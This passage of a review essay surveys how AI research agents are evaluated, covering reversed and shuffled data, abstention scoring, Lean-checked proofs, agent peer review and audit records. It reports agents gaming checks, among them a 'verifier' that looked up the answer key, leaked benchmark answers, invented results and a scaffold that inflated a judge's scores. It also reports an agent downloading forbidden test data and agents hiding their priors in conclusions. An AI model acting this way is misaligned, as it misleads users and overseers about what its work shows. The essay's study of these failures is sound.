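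The researchers also told three models to avoid shortcuts and to give up if they couldn't derive an answer. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing answers that had relied on shortcuts, but the prompt also made the models abandon some problems they could have solved without them.

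### What the agents already knew

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data or because it trusts its own knowledge more. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a meaningless code. The statistic still gave the same answers, but the agent could no longer recall what each gene does.

| Claude models, ten questions | Real gene names | Coded names |
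|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could do the analysis, since hiding the gene names hardly changed their accuracy with data. Their knowledge of the genes seems to have kept them from following the reversed evidence. Credit fell less after withdrawal because the agents could still answer by elimination. One agent wrote that gene "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination".

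In four synthetic genetics problems, where the models had little relevant knowledge to recall, they responded to the evidence but often analysed it badly. When the data were reversed, the Claude models' answers changed accordingly in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). Accuracy was low, from 0% for Haiku to 42% for Opus 5.5.

#### How far the result extends

The study used only 18 questions, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for how often Claude Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. BAISBench has 193 questions of this type, but a single statistic could settle only 22 of them. Zhang and Li dropped four of the 22 because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. In one of those four, the relevant gene was missing from the files.

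The selection of questions may also exaggerate the problem. Six of the 18 questions ask for marker genes, and the Claude models answered 96% of those without data. Questions that need a longer analysis may be harder to answer from memory. The study shows that a model can score 95% while using the data poorly, but we can't infer from it how much other benchmarks overstate how well models use data.

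#### When ignoring the data is reasonable

A more basic objection is that a good biologist might also have answered PECAM1. Suppose a biologist thinks PECAM1 is 1,000 times as likely as PAX7 to be the marker, and that one dataset in 100 has its gene labels mixed up. The reversed data are then about 100 times as likely if PAX7 is the marker as if PECAM1 is. After seeing the data, the biologist should still favour PECAM1 by about 10 to 1 and suspect that the labels are mixed up.

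One agent reasoned much like this. In the data, the researchers had moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, correctly concluded that something was wrong with the data ("the RHO column looks mis-annotated"), and answered rods.

The wording of the tendon question strengthens the objection. The question is which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and editing the file doesn't change which marker the original scientists used.

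Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology, but they reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% against 61%). If sensible doubt explained the agents' behaviour, this difference should have been much larger.

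That reply is convincing for the runs in which the agent mentioned no conflict, but it doesn't justify the measure in cases like RHO. Zhang and Li say that evidence-grounded accuracy doesn't penalise prior knowledge, but an agent that openly rejects reversed data for a good reason fails the third condition. A fairer measure would count such a run separately.

Yang's agents judged the same health records differently for alcohol and vaccination. Yang argues that this matters even when the agent's belief is sensible, because people often delegate an analysis to learn what a particular dataset shows. If the agent mixes in its own beliefs without reporting it, the user can't tell how much of the conclusion came from the data. A biologist who then combines the agent's answer with textbook knowledge will count that knowledge twice.

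The problem also occurs outside biology. Yang gave agents identical election data labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and asked whether someone had manipulated the result. The agents reported manipulation most often under the Venezuelan label and least often under the American one, in line with beliefs they had stated beforehand. An agent can avoid misleading the user by reporting what the data show separately from what it believes.

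#### Shuffled data

An independent test produced more encouraging results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets, which it answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the column names with generic ones.

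On five datasets, the agent clearly answered yes on the real data and gave different answers on the shuffled data. On another five, its average answer on the real data was no. On the remaining dataset, its average answer was 55.8, a weak yes, but its answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data to be trustworthy.

Rewolinski and colleagues report that a yes is not well supported on 6 of the 11 datasets. However, the agent's average answer was no on five of those six, so only one is a clear failure. The larger danger is relying on a single run, which can produce a yes when the average answer is no. The agent's stated confidence was also a poor guide to how stable its conclusion was.

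The question format may explain why this agent did better than those in Zhang and Li's study. An agent that finds no relationship in shuffled data can answer no, but an agent whose gene has disappeared must still pick a gene.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model scored this way should always guess, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

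Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, while "I don't know" still scores 0. A model that answers with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. This threshold would suit a laboratory that loses three times as much by following a wrong lead as it gains from a right one.

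The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it often declined to answer. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −3 and a declined question 0. Under that rule, GPT-5-mini averages −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10.

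Developers who look only at accuracy may also reject a fix for the problem. The researchers had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, the same change raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Telling models the penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself make them well calibrated. When Kalai and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

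A model can abstain more often without weighing its confidence against the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Frontier models responded better to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' test, but a benchmark needs several thresholds to distinguish models that respond to the threshold from those that respond mainly to the wording.

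### A measurement for each failure

Most of the measurements in this table need something besides a list of correct answers, such as repeated runs, edited data or access to the agent's files. That makes them expensive, which helps explain why few benchmarks include them.

| Failure | Feature of the test that hides it | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence doesn't track accuracy | The score ignores stated probabilities | Brier score and AUROC on claims with known outcomes |
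| New results move beliefs too much or too little | The model sees all the evidence at once | Probabilities before and after each result |
| The agent doesn't look for contrary evidence | The test supplies the evidence | Share of the agent's chosen experiments that could refute its hypothesis |
| The answer is right but the explanation is wrong | Nobody grades the explanation | The explanation's predictions under changed conditions |
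| The conclusion goes beyond the data | The answer key fixes how broad the conclusion is | Comparison of each conclusion with its data, and with results from shuffled or random data |
| A paper describes results or work that the record doesn't support | Graders see the paper without the code and logs | Tracing each number and described step to the agent's files |
| A chain of inference breaks, or works only sometimes | One final score, or the best of several attempts | Labelled traces and Pass^k |
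| An equation fits the data but has the wrong form | The test data resemble the data used for fitting | Predictions for new interventions and more extreme conditions |
| The answer comes from memory or elimination | Every run uses the same data | Evidence-grounded accuracy on withdrawn and reversed data |
| The model guesses when it should abstain | Errors and abstentions both score zero | Scores with stated penalties at several thresholds |
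| The model repeats a few familiar hypotheses | The test checks only whether each proposal is valid | Share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds |
| More computation stops helping, or only seems to | Scores near the maximum, or averages that include agents that quit early | Progress per hour worked, on tasks with room to improve |

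## Outside checks and the discoveries made with them

A model whose single answers are unreliable can still produce reliable results if it proposes many candidates and a check independent of the model rejects the bad ones. FunSearch, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues describe, has produced new mathematical results this way. A language model writes programs for a mathematical problem, and the system runs each program and keeps only those that score well.

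### How good the check has to be

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and every true one passes the check. If the false-acceptance rate (the share of false hypotheses that pass) is 5%, the check accepts all 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 17% of the accepted hypotheses are true. If the rate is 0.1%, the check accepts about 10 false ones, and about 91% of the accepted hypotheses are true.

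In general, if a share p of the candidates is true, a share s of the true ones passes and a share f of the false ones passes, then

share of accepted candidates that are true = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

Proposing more candidates can bring more discoveries, but it doesn't make an accepted candidate more likely to be true, because the number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. A better model or a better check does raise that probability, as the table shows for checks that pass every true candidate.

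| Candidates that are true | False-acceptance rate | Accepted candidates that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent checks each accept 5% of false candidates, 0.25% of false candidates pass both, and the share of accepted hypotheses that are true rises from 17% with one check to 80% with two. But if half of the false candidates that pass the first check also pass the second, the share rises only to 29%. Two LLM judges with similar training may well share mistakes in this way.

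The false-acceptance rate can also rise during a search, because a system that optimises for passing the check will find the check's weaknesses. Yang and Shi's scaffold, for example, raised an LLM judge's scores while the share of true hypotheses fell.

### Proofs

Mathematics has the best checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

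The proof also covers GRH, a more general version of the hypothesis. Because the code is certified, we can be sure that the theorem is true, but nobody yet understands the proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof of GRH from the code.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by a model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten led to no posted result. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code. The other 400 or so had to be checked some other way.

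OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That rate is low, but it includes only errors found within a day. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

Torres reports that the Lean code in an OpenAI preprint about matrix multiplication didn't match the stated theorem. So somebody still has to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

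Some mathematical results are easy to check even without Lean. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports on work in Station, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own directions and read one another's papers. Across 12 problems and two further case studies, the agents obtained new results on five problems. One was a set of arrangements for the "kissing" problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The agents fitted 604 spheres in 11 dimensions. A program can verify that none overlap just by comparing all 182,106 pairs of spheres, regardless of how the agents found the arrangements.

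### Proteins that have to bind

An experiment can play the same role if it directly measures the property the model was meant to produce. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model designed binders for 15 targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

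Success rates of 10% to 15% are typical in this field. At 10%, a set of 20 independent designs has an 88% chance of containing at least one that works. The laboratory test shows which ones work, so the designer doesn't need well-calibrated confidence. However, the test establishes only that the protein binds, and a drug also has to be safe and reach its target in the body.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

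Anthropic's other biological result of 2026 is harder to assess. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as an early result from the company's new laboratory and reports that the scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. They asked it to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

*Science and Technology Daily* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports that the search used about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. While reading the raw DNA next to one unusual enzyme, an agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to human reviewers.

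*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a system they call ART, which comes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. ART has three parts, which are a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

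The announcement combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats lie side by side | The DNA sequences |
| The repeats are active | Anthropic's scientists detected separate RNA copies of the units during infection |
| The family is new | The agent's literature search and human review; some biologists dispute the novelty |
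| The RNAs direct the enzyme | Resemblance to known systems; no direct test |

Anthropic's staff did the laboratory work and wrote the paper, so the main check was less independent than the one on the protein designs. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, also reviewed the material. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that Zhang called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology and thought such repeats worth studying.

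Other biologists were annoyed. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports criticism that the company had exaggerated and that earlier work existed. In a widely shared post, one biologist pointed out that finding odd genes next to repeats is often easy, and that the hard part is learning what they do. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) notes that the company's experts don't know what the discovered genes do.

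The agent's work was still useful because, as Yoon and colleagues explain, ordinary software sorts sequences by features that somebody chose in advance and misses other kinds of oddities. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which supports the agent's account of how it spotted the pattern. But noticing an anomaly requires much less inference than explaining it. The result is good evidence that agents can find things worth investigating, but we can infer little from it about whether they could complete the investigation.

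### Findings that researchers had withheld

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether agents can go further on questions that have no score to guide them. For each published machine-learning paper, six agents in Station investigated the main question without access to the paper's results or the web. Three agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The researchers had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they counted how many appeared in the agents' final report with supporting evidence.

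The table compares Station with two other systems that had the same amount of experiment time. AI Scientist-v2 ran separately with each of the three models, so its results are shown as ranges.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 76% | 6% | 6–19% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70% | 33% | 32–37% |
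| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 42% | 7% | 0–11% |
| Average | 63% | 15% | 14–21% |

The models' training data may include some of these papers, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain Station's lead, because the other systems used the same models. The scaffold therefore made a large difference here, unlike in Ríos-García and colleagues' comparison of two simple loops.

Two additions to Station were meant to stop agents from abandoning hard questions for easy ones. A supervising agent held the others to their research plans, and every 50 rounds each agent had to reconsider whether its work was important. Without these additions, Station's score on the first question fell from 76% to 58%. That is still far above the other systems' scores, so most of Station's advantage must come from something else, perhaps from having several agents pursue different ideas.

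The score measures how many known findings the agents recovered, not how many of their other claims were true. A report of about 8,000 words could recover most of a paper's findings and also contain many mistakes. The agents also had poor judgement about what to study. One of the first paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5.

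Two further questions had no original paper to recover. Some of the agents' findings matched work that other researchers published after the models' training data ended. One such finding was that halving the output of a vision model's last two layers while it processes the prompt reduces visual mistakes. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40 on a small test, and the gain held on a larger test. Agreement with other researchers' work is better evidence than a high score from a judge, but it covers only the findings that Du and Chung selected for checking.

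### 936 agents checking one another

The 936 agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks also reviewed one another's work. Maier summarises the preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues on this experiment. People in 35 laboratories chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments used fairly small open-weight models, so other agents could rerun them.

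The agents reported failures as well as successes. In the first laboratory, 20 agents corrected their own claims a total of 32 times, often within hours. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Reviewers who read only the text could barely tell sound drafts from broken ones. In a journal that the agents founded, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Since 6 of the 16 corrected drafts and 5 of the 16 broken ones escaped the objection, escaping it multiplied the odds that a draft was sound by only 1.2.

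Testing the criticisms with code worked much better. One editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The results overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The criticisms were therefore useful, but somebody had to run the scripts to find out which ones were right.

In another case, an agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a problem in each. One used a "verifier" that only looked up answers in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

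Code can't show whether authors interpreted a correct number properly. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, so that conclusion is an overinterpretation even when the code and data are flawless.

#### Rigour and novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is weak. Two Gemini models compared agent papers with 202 human preprints and scored the agent papers about 2 points higher out of 10. The models received only the text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations tested in the same project failed a simple check with scrambled words. The overall advantage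 also came entirely from the first laboratory, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The gap in novelty was only 0.39 points on the same scale, but it was much larger in a second comparison, which covered continual learning (training models on new tasks without making them forget old ones).

| Continual-learning papers | Agents (125) | People (166) |
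|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The human papers all came from leading conferences, which select for new methods and better results. The agents' papers weren't selected this way, and their community rewarded negative results. Some of the gap would remain in a fairer comparison, but these figures can't show how much.

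### Records that expose errors

Training on a proper scoring rule changes the model's judgements, while most other remedies make its work easier to check without changing the model.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes one outside check, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register with a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence. It may call a hypothesis supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. In one run, GPT-5.5 assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation of how atoms arrange themselves in certain crystals, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing the explanation.

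In three runs with the protocol, 78% of the steps that followed new evidence were changes of belief. An agent that only made and revised plans recorded no changes of belief in its three runs. But the protocol gives the agent a tool for recording beliefs, so the difference partly reflects which agent had the tool. The study didn't compare how often the two agents' conclusions were correct.

The protocol also does little to restrain a confident agent. The agent itself certifies that its evidence is sound and chooses the new probability, which language models often get wrong. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favourite ideas severely enough.

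*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCIENTIST, a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. A project can't move past a stage until a separate validator has inspected the outputs. The researchers audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems, then used GPT-6 Astra with web access to look for evidence on the claims they had been unable to check.

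| Audited claim records | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 362 | 344 |
| Contradicted by the evidence in the first audit | 3 | 14 |
| Impossible to check in the first audit | 26 | 172 |
| Of these, contradicted after the wider search | 1 | 34 |

The main benefit was that far more claims could be checked. The claims were probably also more accurate, since the two searches together contradicted about 1% of XCIENTIST's claims and 14% of the other systems'. But each system made its own claims, so XCIENTIST's may have been easier to get right. The labels are also uncertain, because human reviewers kept only 14 of 20.

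The records also improved the research at least once. The agent was supposed to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but it replaced the model instead, and the forecasts got worse. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the correction.

#### Audit agents

An audit agent searches another agent's records for mistakes, as the supervising agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did when they caught invented results. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. With the full records, an auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol scored an F1 of 0.965. F1 combines the share of altered claims that were flagged with the share of flagged claims that had been altered, and a perfect score is 1. With only the report, the auditor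 scored 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered ones.

Audit agents also helped human reviewers find errors. In a very small test, eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four with an audit agent and the full records found 3.5 errors each on average, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25.

Planted errors are easier to find than many real ones because they contradict the records. If an agent designs a bad experiment and reports it faithfully, the records and the paper will agree. Even so, auditors found a serious real problem in DiscoveryAgent's own work. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, the agent had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The researchers corrected the result by returning to an earlier checkpoint, blocking the download and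 repeating the later work.

### Tests that can change the conclusion

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* recommends that agents spend their effort trying to disprove a claim before anyone publishes it. To show the danger of skipping this step, it describes two agents that analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find a link between vitamin D and depression, and the other to find none. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

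The two results conflict less than the paper and the agents' conclusions suggest. The first agent found that people with 10 extra units of vitamin D scored 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire. The second found a difference of +0.005 points, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis doesn't rule out the link. Both analyses suggest that any association is tiny.

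POPPER, a system from 2025, tests a hypothesis with a series of attempts to refute it. Each attempt produces an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. POPPER multiplies the e-values. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%. A laboratory can therefore choose its false-acceptance rate in advance, including the strict rate that made 91% of accepted hypotheses true in the earlier example. A stricter rate requires a higher threshold, which more true hypotheses will fail to reach.

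This limit holds only if every test is valid and relevant, because no threshold can correct for a test of the wrong thing. In one of POPPER's mistakes, an agent found a significant link between DNA variants and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell, and wrongly took this as support for the hypothesis. POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time, but it can only analyse existing databases, not run new experiments.

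Systems that include an outside check in their research cycle are still rare. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that ran a full cycle autonomously, seven only reran their own procedures, and one reported a check that nobody outside had confirmed. The only one with an externally validated check was built before research agents used language models.
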